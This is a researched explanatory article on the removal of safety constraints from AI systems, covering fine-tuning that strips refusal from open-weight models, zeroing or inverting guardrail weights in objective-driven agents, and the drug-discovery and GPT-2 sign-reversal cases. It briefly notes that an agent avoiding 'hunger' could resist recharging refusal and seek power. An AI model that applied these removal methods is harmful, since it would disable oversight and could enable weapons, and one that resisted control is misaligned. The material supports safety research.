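# How easily safety constraints can be removed from AI systems whose goals are cheap to change

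## Goals, constraints and who can change them

A safety constraint is a term, rule or learned tendency that stops an AI system from doing certain things it is able to do. If the constraint is held in a small part of the system, and someone can change that part while leaving the rest alone, then removing the constraint takes about as much effort as changing that part, however much effort the developer put into the rest.

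Some AI systems are deliberately designed with an objective component, which scores outcomes or states the goal, separate from the parts that predict and plan. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed a well-known architecture of this kind. The separation is useful because an owner can give the system a new goal and keep its abilities, which is known as goal retargeting. But the separation by itself doesn't prevent other people from changing the goal, or ensure that the new goal includes the old constraints.

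Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no identifiable component that holds their objective. Their trained constraints are stored in the same learned numbers as their knowledge. Researchers have still found cheap ways to remove those constraints. Most measurements of how easily this can be done come from language models, because so many people use and study them.

### Abilities and objectives

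A language model is a neural network, made up of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, which sets its strength, and training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. During pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

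Post-training comes next and uses less computing power but a great deal of human labour. Much of it is fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small dataset. Developers may supply examples of good answers for the model to imitate, or reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Refusal, a language model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, comes largely from this stage. Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added parameters that changes the model's behaviour. Google Cloud offers adapter tuning to its customers and describes it as updating a relatively small subset of the model's parameters.

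The expensive training stage supplies most of the ability, and a later, cheaper one supplies the refusal. A model can refuse a request that it is able to answer. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its disposition, which determines how much it will give. Refusal is part of the disposition, so an attacker may be able to defeat it without teaching the model anything new.

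In a system with an objective component, the same division is between modules. The predictor and planner supply the ability, and the objective component determines which reachable outcomes the system aims at. A constraint might then be a single term in the score that heavily penalizes certain outcomes.

A constraint can also sit outside the model, where it is most separable. Developers often surround a model with filters that screen requests and answers, and these can be valuable while the developer runs them. But a user with access to the model itself can trivially disable them, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out.

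### Removal cost

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so that a practical defence can only hope to make the job onerous. That turns durability into a question of price. Removal cost is the least compute, data and skill needed to defeat a constraint while keeping a stated share of the system's abilities. In symbols, for a model $M$ and a possible change $a$ that turns it into $a(M)$:

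$$C(M) = \min_a \{\, \text{cost}(a) \;:\; h(a(M)) > \varphi \ \text{ and } \ u(a(M)) \ge s \cdot u(M) \,\}$$

Here $h$ measures harmful behaviour, and $\varphi$ is the maximum level the defender will tolerate. For language models, $h$ is often the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers after an attack. The function $u$ is a score on tests of ordinary ability, and $s$ is the share of that score that the model must keep.

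The threshold comes from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which measures the attacker's budget in training steps. It defines resistance as "strong" if harmfulness never passes the threshold, however long the attacker trains, and "weak" if passing it takes more steps than the budget allows. If Casper and colleagues are right, weak resistance is the most that anyone can achieve once the weights are public. Training steps are a convenient but incomplete measure of what an attacker needs. An attacker with plenty of compute and little skill may still fail, while one who downloads a copy whose safety constraints someone else has already removed needs hardly any of either.

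The removal cost is hard to measure because the formula takes a minimum. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the cost, but a failed attack shows very little, since an untried one may succeed at a lower cost.

Without the second condition, the definition would count an attack as successful even if it ruined the model. A model with enough of its weights scrambled will stop refusing, but it will also stop making sense. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards hold up, therefore accepts an attack only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning falls by no more than 10 percent of its original value. Without this limit, the automatic grader rated some models as harmful even though their abilities had decayed so far that they might be of little practical help. The test is a fair stand-in for several others. When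 its score fell by 10 percent or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10 percent in 79 to 89 percent of cases.

The choice of share also matters. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit from 10 to 20 percent, their attacks produced models that were even more harmful, so a removal cost is hard to interpret without its $s$. They also concede that an attack may not always need to meet the second condition to succeed. Someone who wants a stream of abuse can use a damaged model, while someone who wants expert help with a difficult task needs nearly all of the original model's capability. Attackers cannot assume they will meet the condition, since *Guardrails Under Test* notes that models stripped of refusal can show measurable losses in performance.

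The cost of removing a safety constraint is best judged against the cost of building the system. A leading general-purpose model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 of compute. The two figures belong to different generations of model, so their ratio is only a rough guide, but removal would still be far cheaper after any plausible correction. The cost of building also limits how much an attacker would have reason to spend on removal. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* excludes attackers who can afford to train a large model from scratch, which is reasonable because they don't need to remove the constraints from someone else's model.

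### Three people who might change a system

Tampering means changing a model's weights or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while working on a request) in a way that weakens its safeguards, whether deliberately or by accident. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard withstands such changes, measured by the effort and resources needed to remove it. This requirement affects people differently, depending on their access to the model and what they are trying to do.

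A careless operator weakens a constraint without meaning to, for instance by fine-tuning for a harmless task. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the accident risks of open models, because fine-tuning on benign and commonly used datasets has eroded safeguards. The operator may be working on a downloaded copy of the weights or through a developer's service, and can alter whatever that access allows.

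The cost of removing a constraint gives little protection against this person, because the operator is already paying for the training for another purpose and removes the constraint as a side effect. The operator may not notice the loss if they test the model only on the new task. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, distinguish a "safety regime", where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime", where motivated attackers have varying skill and budgets. A defence that fails against these attackers may still be worth having to prevent accidents, but it has to allow harmless training. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that a defence which blocks all further training would give people with innocent purposes a strong reason to undo it.

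Under hosted access, the customer uses a model through the developer's servers, and the weights stay there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several degrees of this access. Some users reach a model only through an application, while others send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model by supplying training examples, but the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. A customer can therefore change the instructions, the training examples and, indirectly, an adapter or the weights. The developer still controls the filters around the model and the checks on the training.

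According to Microsoft's documentation, its Azure cloud service screens a customer's training data and fails the fine-tuning job if it finds harmful content above a set level of severity. The service then tests the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. A host can also verify who its customers are, watch for misuse and reverse a mistake. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which went back to an earlier version of its model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

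Safety constraints can be removed even from a hosted model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's trained protections through its fine-tuning API, though it considers removal far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. OpenAI is phasing out this form of access. According to its *Deprecations* page, on 7 May 2026 the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

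An attacker who has the weights faces none of these controls. Attackers usually get them from an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary models. Attackers could also steal weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly documented case as of December 2025. An attacker with the weights can change the architecture, the measure of error that guides training, the way the model generates its answers, and any weight or activation. The developer cannot monitor these changes or recall the model. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o reversal with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, whose release OpenAI cannot reverse.

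Tse and colleagues observe that a single modified copy of a model can reach many users, so one person's work may remove the constraints for everyone else. They also argue that, for the largest open-weight models, the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial compute and expertise. That barrier comes from the size of the models and would exist even if they had no safety constraints.

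### What makes a constraint durable

How easily a constraint can be removed depends on whether it is separate from the rest of the system, whether the rest can work without it, and whether anyone can protect it.

Components that are separate on an engineer's diagram may still depend on each other. A planner that has only ever trained with one objective may predict badly in the situations a different objective leads it into, in which case the attacker has to retrain more than one component. A constraint can also be easy to isolate even though it has no component of its own. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that training which sharpens a model's distinction between good and bad behaviour may also make that distinction easier to invert. Once the distinction is separate from everything else the model has learned, an attacker may be able to reverse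 it without disturbing the rest. The column supports this mainly with worked illustrations, so it is better read as a hypothesis about where constraints sit than as a measurement of how hard they are to remove.

An agent that plans by scoring outcomes needs something to score them with, so an attacker who removes its objective component has to supply a substitute. But the attacker can delete one penalty term inside that component without replacing it, since the planner can carry on with the remaining terms. *Guardrails Under Test* expects that guardrails in "a thin layer above a capable model" will likely always be removable, and would prefer refusal to be built in so deeply that removing it also destroys the model's abilities. Every change that pushed $h$ above $\varphi$ would then also push $u$ below the required share. The commentary adds that no developer of open-weight models has convincingly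 demonstrated such refusal in public.

How a system can be protected depends on who holds it. While it runs on the developer's own servers, access controls can keep customers from changing its goals or constraints. Once others have the weights, the protection has to be built into the weights themselves. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* mentions cryptographic schemes that prevent anyone from modifying the weights without authorisation. If a system has a separate objective component, locking only that component would not be enough, because an attacker could build a new one and connect it to the unlocked predictor and planner.

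## How an agent with a separate objective is given a new one

Yann LeCun's design is a useful example of an agent with a separate objective component, because he describes the component in some detail and wants its safety terms to be permanent.

### From perception to action

In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) describes an agent with six modules, though much of the design is still a sketch. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings. A world model predicts how that state would change after a given series of actions. A cost module gives each state a single number, the agent's "discomfort", and an actor looks for actions that keep the number low. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

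To make a decision, the actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores. The actor keeps revising its proposal to lower the total until the total stops falling. The agent carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, unlike the classical one, the agent learns its world model and part of its cost function.

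The cost of a state $s$ is the sum of an intrinsic cost and a critic:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The designer hard-wires each term $IC_i$ of the intrinsic cost. For a robot, these terms might penalise a flat battery, extreme heat or the handling of dangerous tools. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) also mentions violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The terms $TC_j$ make up the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost so that the agent doesn't have to simulate everything that might happen. By setting the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, the configurator can direct the agent towards different subgoals at different times.

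LeCun's 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, separates the task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, from guardrail objectives, which penalise unsafe states. The actor minimises them together. The task objective applies to the final state, while the guardrails apply to the whole predicted path, so a dangerous step counts against a plan even if the plan ends well. The agent can also plan at several levels, with guardrails at each. On a trip from New York to Paris, the top level aims to reduce the distance to Paris, and the level below is therefore given the goal of reaching the airport. LeCun wants such systems to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a later post, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, he named submission to humans and empathy as the main guardrails, along with many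 simple ones such as not running people over.

A small working planner of this kind already exists. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, released one with LeCun as a co-author. A user gives it a goal in the form of an image, and it searches for the actions $a$ with the lowest

$$E(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert f(x_g) - \hat z_t \rVert$$

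where $f(x_g)$ is the encoded goal image, $\hat z_t$ is the state that the world model predicts at step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps. In a simulated environment of two rooms, the best model reached its goal 97 percent of the time, even though the agent must sometimes move away from the goal before it can reach it.

The goal image isn't used to train the world model. The training formula rewards accurate prediction and adds terms that keep the learned representations from becoming trivial. A user can therefore change the destination by supplying a different image, without retraining anything. Terver and colleagues show that changing the goal this way is easy, but their planner's score has no guardrail term, so they don't test how well a guardrail would survive the change.

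### Who makes the cost immutable

LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". He warns that the agent's behaviour might otherwise collapse or drift towards something bad. A developer can easily protect this module from the agent's own learning, because training only adjusts the parameters specified in the training code.

Keeping people from changing the module is harder, because someone who holds the code and the weights can rewrite it or leave it out. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steve Byrnes collects everything specific that LeCun's paper says about the intrinsic cost, and none of those passages describes a mechanism that would stop this. After a release, anyone with a copy can ignore the requirement that the module be "immutable", unless the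 developer adds technical protection such as a cryptographic lock.

Even if the intrinsic cost is locked, it might still be possible to remove a safety constraint. In LeCun's formula the terms $IC_i$ are fixed, but the configurator sets their weights $u_i$. Setting a safety term's weight to zero removes the constraint without altering the term. The 2024 lecture describes the guardrail terms as immutable but doesn't specify whether their weights are too. It is also unclear how a developer would train the configurator not to change those weights, since Meta AI listed the configurator's construction and training among the parts of the design still to be worked out.

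The intrinsic cost also depends on the perception module and the world model, because it scores the states they estimate or predict. If someone retrains those modules so that a hazard no longer shows up in the state, the penalty for that hazard will not apply, even though it is unchanged. This attack takes more work than changing a weight and risks damaging the agent's abilities, but it means that protecting the objective component alone is not enough to protect the constraint.

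LeCun's support for openness makes enforcing guardrails a practical question for his own programme. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he argues that keeping AI systems "under lock and key" would let a few companies control what people read and see. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports a talk in which he supported both built-in guardrails and open-source development. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he has since left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in seed funding. If anyone releases an agent of this type openly, everyone who downloads it will control the guardrails on their copy.

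### What to write in the module

Byrnes instead doubts that anyone knows what to put in the intrinsic cost, an objection that would stand even if nobody ever tampered with that cost.

Some of the terms LeCun suggests could make an agent harder to control. An agent that wants to avoid "hunger", which a designer might implement as a low battery, has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. Pain and curiosity raise similar problems. Byrnes adds that deleting those three terms wouldn't be enough, because many goals give an agent reasons to acquire power and to keep people from changing what it wants.

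The terms meant to produce kindness are vaguer, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame for whether nearby humans are happy, in pain or praising the robot. The developer trains a network to reproduce the ratings, freezes it and installs it in the cost module. An agent with this module might score very well by strapping people into beds and drugging them until they thanked it. The planner makes such errors more likely to matter because it searches for the best score, even in situations unlike any the raters saw. The critic has the same weakness because it must also evaluate plans unlike its past experience.

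The difficulty of removing a constraint is therefore not evidence that the constraint is good. If the frozen network is wrong, making it impossible to change preserves the mistake, and a developer who discovers the mistake needs the kind of access that LeCun's requirement rules out to fix it.

### A route with one hazard

A planner chooses between a short route, which is 4 units long and crosses one hazard, and a long route, which is 8 units long and crosses none. It adds a penalty $w$ to a route's length for each hazard and takes the route with the lower total. The short route's total is therefore $4 + w$, while the long route's is always 8.

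| Hazard weight $w$ | Short route | Long route | Planner takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 8 | long |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | long |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | short |
| 0 | 4 | 8 | short |

The routes tie when the weight is exactly 4, and the planner crosses the hazard when the weight is lower. Its map, predictions and search method do not change. It is also just as good at finding the best route under its objective, so the change easily meets the requirement that the system keep its abilities. Removing the constraint takes almost no compute or data, but it still requires the skill to find the right number and the access to change it.

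The table also shows that a partial change can go unnoticed. Halving the weight from 10 to 5 leaves the planner on the long route, so someone who tested only these two routes would conclude that the constraint was intact. On a map where the detour cost 12, a weight of 10 would still keep the planner off the hazard route (14 against 12), but a weight of 5 would not (9 against 12).

A careless operator can produce the same result without changing the hazard weight. Suppose the operator triples the weight on travel to get faster deliveries. The short route now scores 12 plus the hazard penalty of 10, or 22, while the long one scores 24. The planner picks the lower score and crosses the hazard, because the penalty is now smaller relative to travel. A rule that excluded hazardous routes before scoring would have prevented this, but locking the penalty would not. An attacker with the code could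 still delete that rule as easily as the penalty.

### Values that separate what happens from what it is worth

Many agents learn a value for each action instead of simulating their options every time they act. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value. These values depend on the rewards the agent was trained on, so a new goal would normally require relearning them. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to store the values that avoids most of this relearning.

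They describe each step the agent takes with a list of features $\phi$, such as the distance it travelled and whether it entered a hazard. A list of weights $w$ states how much each feature is worth, and the reward for the step is

$$r = \phi \cdot w$$

The value of an action is the expected sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. Because $w$ is the same at every step, it can be taken outside the sum:

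$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \phi_{t+i+1}\Big] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, the rule by which it chooses later actions. The weights $w$ specify how much each feature is worth. When the weights change, the agent multiplies the same $\psi$ by the new $w$ to get new values for its actions.

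In the route example, ignoring the discount, $\psi$ is $(4, 1)$ for the short route and $(8, 0)$ for the long one. With $w = (-1, -10)$, the values are −14 and −8, so the agent takes the long route. Changing $w$ to $(-1, -3)$ makes the values −7 and −8, and the agent switches to the short route without relearning anything.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms, where an agent collected objects of three classes on its way to a goal. They ran 250 tasks of 20,000 steps each and drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class in every task, so an object worth collecting in one task might be worth avoiding in the next. Agents with successor features earned on average more than twice as much reward as an agent that used an earlier method for reusing old policies. The successor-feature agents had to estimate each new $w$ from the rewards they received,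 but this is much simpler than relearning the values. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved at reaching the other 8. The researchers supplied $w$ directly in that experiment, as someone editing an objective component would.

The method assumes that the environment behaves as before and that the features stay fixed. A new goal that depends on something no feature measures is harder to specify, although *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extends the performance guarantees to some such goals. An attacker who only wants to remove a penalty doesn't face that difficulty, because the agent must already have had a feature for the hazard to avoid it, and the attacker can always set that feature's weight to zero.

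A bigger limit is that each $\psi^\pi$ describes the results of one policy. Suppose the short route has a turning just before the hazard, and the agent's only policy always takes it. The successor features for setting out on the short route then include turning back, and the agent has no record of what would happen if it kept going. With a new $w$ it can re-evaluate its old behaviour, but it can't immediately evaluate behaviour it never learned. Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem by storing several policies and choosing, in each state, the action that looks best under any of them. They prove that the result is at least as good as every stored policy, apart from a term for errors in the estimates. They also limit how far it can fall short of the best possible policy for the new goal:

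$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w_{\text{new}} - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here $w_j$ are the goals for which the agent already has policies, $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size that the features of a step can have, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the stored values. The guarantee is strong when the new goal is close to an old one and weakens as the distance grows. Removing a penalty of 10 moves the goal ten times as far as removing a penalty of 1. The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, though, and an agent can lose much less, as in the simple two-route case, where it loses nothing.

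### Retargeting a search inside a trained network

LeCun and Barreto label the goal in advance. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth considers a network whose goal is unlabeled. He proposes finding the goal and replacing it, a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search".

The strategy assumes that the network forms internal concepts that match the ones people care about, which Wentworth calls natural abstractions. It also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the network, which can pursue different targets. A developer with good enough interpretability tools, which work out what a network's internal numbers represent, would locate the concept of the desired goal and the search process, then connect the two.

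Training may leave a network pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, and alignment researchers have devised elaborate schemes to prevent this. If Wentworth's assumptions hold, developers could instead replace the unwanted goal directly with one edit. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the strategy robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slight error in the target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to repeat the edit during training, before a badly aimed search became capable enough to cause trouble.

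The edit would work equally well to replace a good goal with a bad one. Most of the work would be finding the concept and the search process. If a developer published their locations for an open-weight model, or the tools for finding them, later users would have little left to do.

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, doubted the assumption about search in the comments on Wentworth's post. Searching through possibilities is slow compared with using heuristics, the rules of thumb that pick out promising options. A model that can perform only $10^{15}$ operations can't evaluate $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of its competence is in generating those plans, and changing the target of the final comparison may not achieve much. Shah gave the example of A*, a standard search algorithm that decides which paths to explore first by estimating the remaining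 distance to the goal. He argued that giving a powerful A* system a new goal would require changing the estimate as well as the goal, because the estimate is highly specific to the goal.

Another commenter illustrated the point with Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised knowledge about winning. Someone could set its search to maximise the most pawns it has at any one time. But its rules for judging whether a move helps it win would no longer speed up the search, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good rules for pawns would probably take a separate learning process. The commenter expected the retargeted system to lose badly to systems specialised for the new goal, because good rules multiply the speed of a search.

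Wentworth replied that a general search process can generate its own heuristics. In a maze, for example, it can estimate the remaining distance by ignoring the walls and measuring a straight line to the goal. This works for any start and finish, so the heuristic depends much more on the environment than on the goal. He also noted that people take on new tasks all the time. One colleague's job had included building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad before Christmas. A process that can switch between such tasks must be retargetable, and Wentworth proposed to set only its "outermost call" and let it choose its own subproblems.

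Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly have this structure, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. But he expected real systems to rely more on knowledge tuned to their training and less on search. They disagreed about what training produces, and had little evidence to settle it beyond experiments such as those on a small network that solves mazes.

The Stockfish argument applies more strongly to replacing a goal than to removing a constraint. If someone deleted a chess program's rule against sacrificing its queen, the program would still play to win. Most of its knowledge about winning would remain useful, though it might handle queen sacrifices clumsily at first. Part of the dispute doesn't apply to LeCun's agent, because its designer builds the search explicitly and labels the objective. But the agent's critic is a learned heuristic specific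 to its goal.

### When the critic still reflects the old goal

Suppose the planner in the route example simulates only the first unit of travel on each route and relies on the critic for the rest. The critic was trained when the hazard weight was 10, so it predicts a remaining cost of 13 on the short route (3 for travel and 10 for the hazard) and 7 on the long one. The planner adds 1 to each for the first unit of travel, compares 14 with 8, and takes the long route.

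Now someone sets the hazard weight to zero. The simulated part of the short route contains no hazard, so it still adds 1 to the total, and the critic still predicts 13 for the rest. The totals remain 14 for the short route and 8 for the other, so the agent keeps avoiding a hazard that its objective no longer penalises. The critic's prediction falls to 3, and the short route's total to 4, only after the critic has retrained. A planner that simulated both routes to the end would have responded to the new weight immediately, but it would have needed more computation for every decision.

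LeCun's agent can also preserve an old constraint through a reactive policy. Because planning is slow, he lets the agent train this policy to imitate the planner's choices and then act without planning. A policy trained on plans made under the old weight would keep taking the long route, whatever the cost module now contains.

Experiments with other agents suggest that outdated values are a real obstacle. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen and colleagues (2020) devised a test with two end points, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. Once an agent has learned to head for the better one, the experimenters cut that end point's reward from 4 to 1 and let the agent experience only the area around it. This local change alters the best course of action almost everywhere. An agent that makes good use of its model should work out that the other end point is now better, but MuZero, a DeepMind program that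 learns a model of the games it plays, did not.

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues improved the test and found that two other well-known agents with learned models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly. To find out why, they compared three much simpler agents in a grid world. All three did equally well on the original task, but only one found the new best policy after the change. It predicted one step ahead and kept updating the values of randomly chosen states. The second also predicted one step ahead but updated only the state it was in, so its values for other states stayed outdated. Wan and colleagues believe that this partly explains MuZero's failure. The third updated randomly chosen states, as the successful agent did, but its model predicted two steps ahead, and those predictions were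 right only if the agent kept behaving as it had under the old goal. The old goal had therefore affected what the model learned, even though the agent's designers had kept prediction and reward separate.

After the change, both failing agents mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, while an agent with no model kept collecting the reduced reward of 1. An attacker who changes an objective but not the learned values might cause a similar failure, and the attack would then not meet the requirement to preserve the system's abilities.

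These experiments probably overstate the difficulty for someone who can edit the objective. The agents had to discover the new reward through experience in one small area, whereas an editor knows the new score for every state. LeCun's critic learns from stored states, which can include ones the world model has imagined, and their later intrinsic costs. Someone with the edited cost function could therefore rescore those states and retrain the critic without collecting new experience in the world. The fault may also be fixable in the agents themselves. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes that they selectively discard old experience so they can adapt.

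An attacker facing an outdated critic therefore has to retrain one module as well as change a number. How much work that adds depends on the size of the critic compared with the rest of the system, and LeCun expects the most complex part to be the world model, which an attacker can leave alone. In the simple two-route case, successor features would remove the need for retraining, because they store the number of hazards separately from the penalty for each one. Making an agent's values easier for its owner to update therefore also reduces the accidental protection they give.

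For a careless operator, the delay could be worse than no protection. An operator who lowers the hazard weight and tests the agent the same day may see it take the long route around the hazard and conclude that nothing important has changed. But LeCun's agent keeps storing states and costs as it works and can use them to retrain its critic. As retraining replaces the critic's old predictions, the agent may start to cross the hazard weeks after the edit.

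## Experiments in which an objective was changed

How easily someone can change an objective depends largely on how it got into the system. Reversing a sign in the code has been enough to make a system with a hand-coded objective seek what its designers wanted it to avoid. But when a neural network learned its goal during training, researchers have redirected it only some of the time, even after finding where the network represents the goal.

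### A penalty turned into a reward

In 2020 the organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that looks for drugs for rare and communicable diseases, to speak about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company had never considered the question. Its software proposes molecules and scores them on predicted properties, with a penalty for toxicity. To prepare the talk, the company changed the penalty to a reward, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

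Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues ran the altered program overnight. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the program produced 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours on an ordinary computer. Some were known chemical weapons and many were new. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

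The safety constraint already included much of what was needed to reverse the objective, because the predictions used to steer the program away from toxic molecules could also be used to steer it towards them.

Reversing a penalty also does more than removing it. In the earlier route example, suppose the hazard is on the 8-unit route instead and the 4-unit route is clear. If someone sets the hazard weight to zero, the planner still takes the short route, which avoids the hazard. If someone sets it to −10, the long route's total falls to −2, and the planner takes that route through the hazard. Similarly, if the company had deleted the toxicity penalty, its search would have ignored toxicity, and some candidates might have been toxic by chance. Reversing the penalty directed the search toward toxic candidates.

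Six hours is a poor estimate of how long it would take to do harm. The team made no molecules and chose not to narrow down the list or test anything on it, so the candidates' toxicity is only a prediction. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating candidates so quickly could still speed up the development of a weapon. The costs of ordinary drug design support some of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's caution. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for cancer drugs, describes the cost of generating a molecule as negligible compared with the cost of evaluating it.

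The six hours are more informative about how easily the constraint can be removed. Nobody measured how well the altered program would have done its normal job, but the known weapons in its output suggest that the search still worked. Removing the constraint this easily requires having the software and understanding it, as Urbina and Ekins did. They proposed restricting other people's access to such programs, for example by checking users' credentials or offering the programs only through an API. Ekins suggested that the API could return only molecules chosen to minimise toxicity, which would leave the score under the owner's control.

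### A reward with its sign reversed

The drug-discovery team reversed their objective on purpose, but researchers at OpenAI did much the same thing by accident in 2019. They were fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. People picked the best of four continuations of a passage, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly.

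A language model trained only to raise that score can lose its grasp of English. When the researchers trained one that way in a related test, it wrote strings of repeated words. They therefore normally subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that training maximised the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score for continuing passage $x$ with text $y$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\rho$ is the original. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective has the form

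$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This formula has separate factors for ability and objective. The ability factor, $\rho$, is how likely the original model was to write the text, and it reflects the model's command of English. The objective factor depends only on the score.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. This makes sense if the first reversal applied to the whole objective and the second restored the penalty's original sign. Training would then have maximised $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, for which the best model is $\rho\, e^{-r/\beta}$. Suppose two continuations are equally likely under the original model, one scores a point higher than the other,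 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The intended training would ideally favour the better one by $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. After the bug, the odds would be 7.4 to 1 in favour of the worse one, with $\rho$ unchanged.

The reward included a safety constraint, because the people comparing texts were instructed to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. After the reward's sign was reversed, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when it was continuing an innocent passage. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) calls this "maximally bad output". The strength of the constraint determined how the model failed, because training now gave the highest reward to the texts that people had rated lowest.

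The researchers were asleep while the model trained and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers halt a production line, so that anyone rating texts could stop a run that was going wrong.

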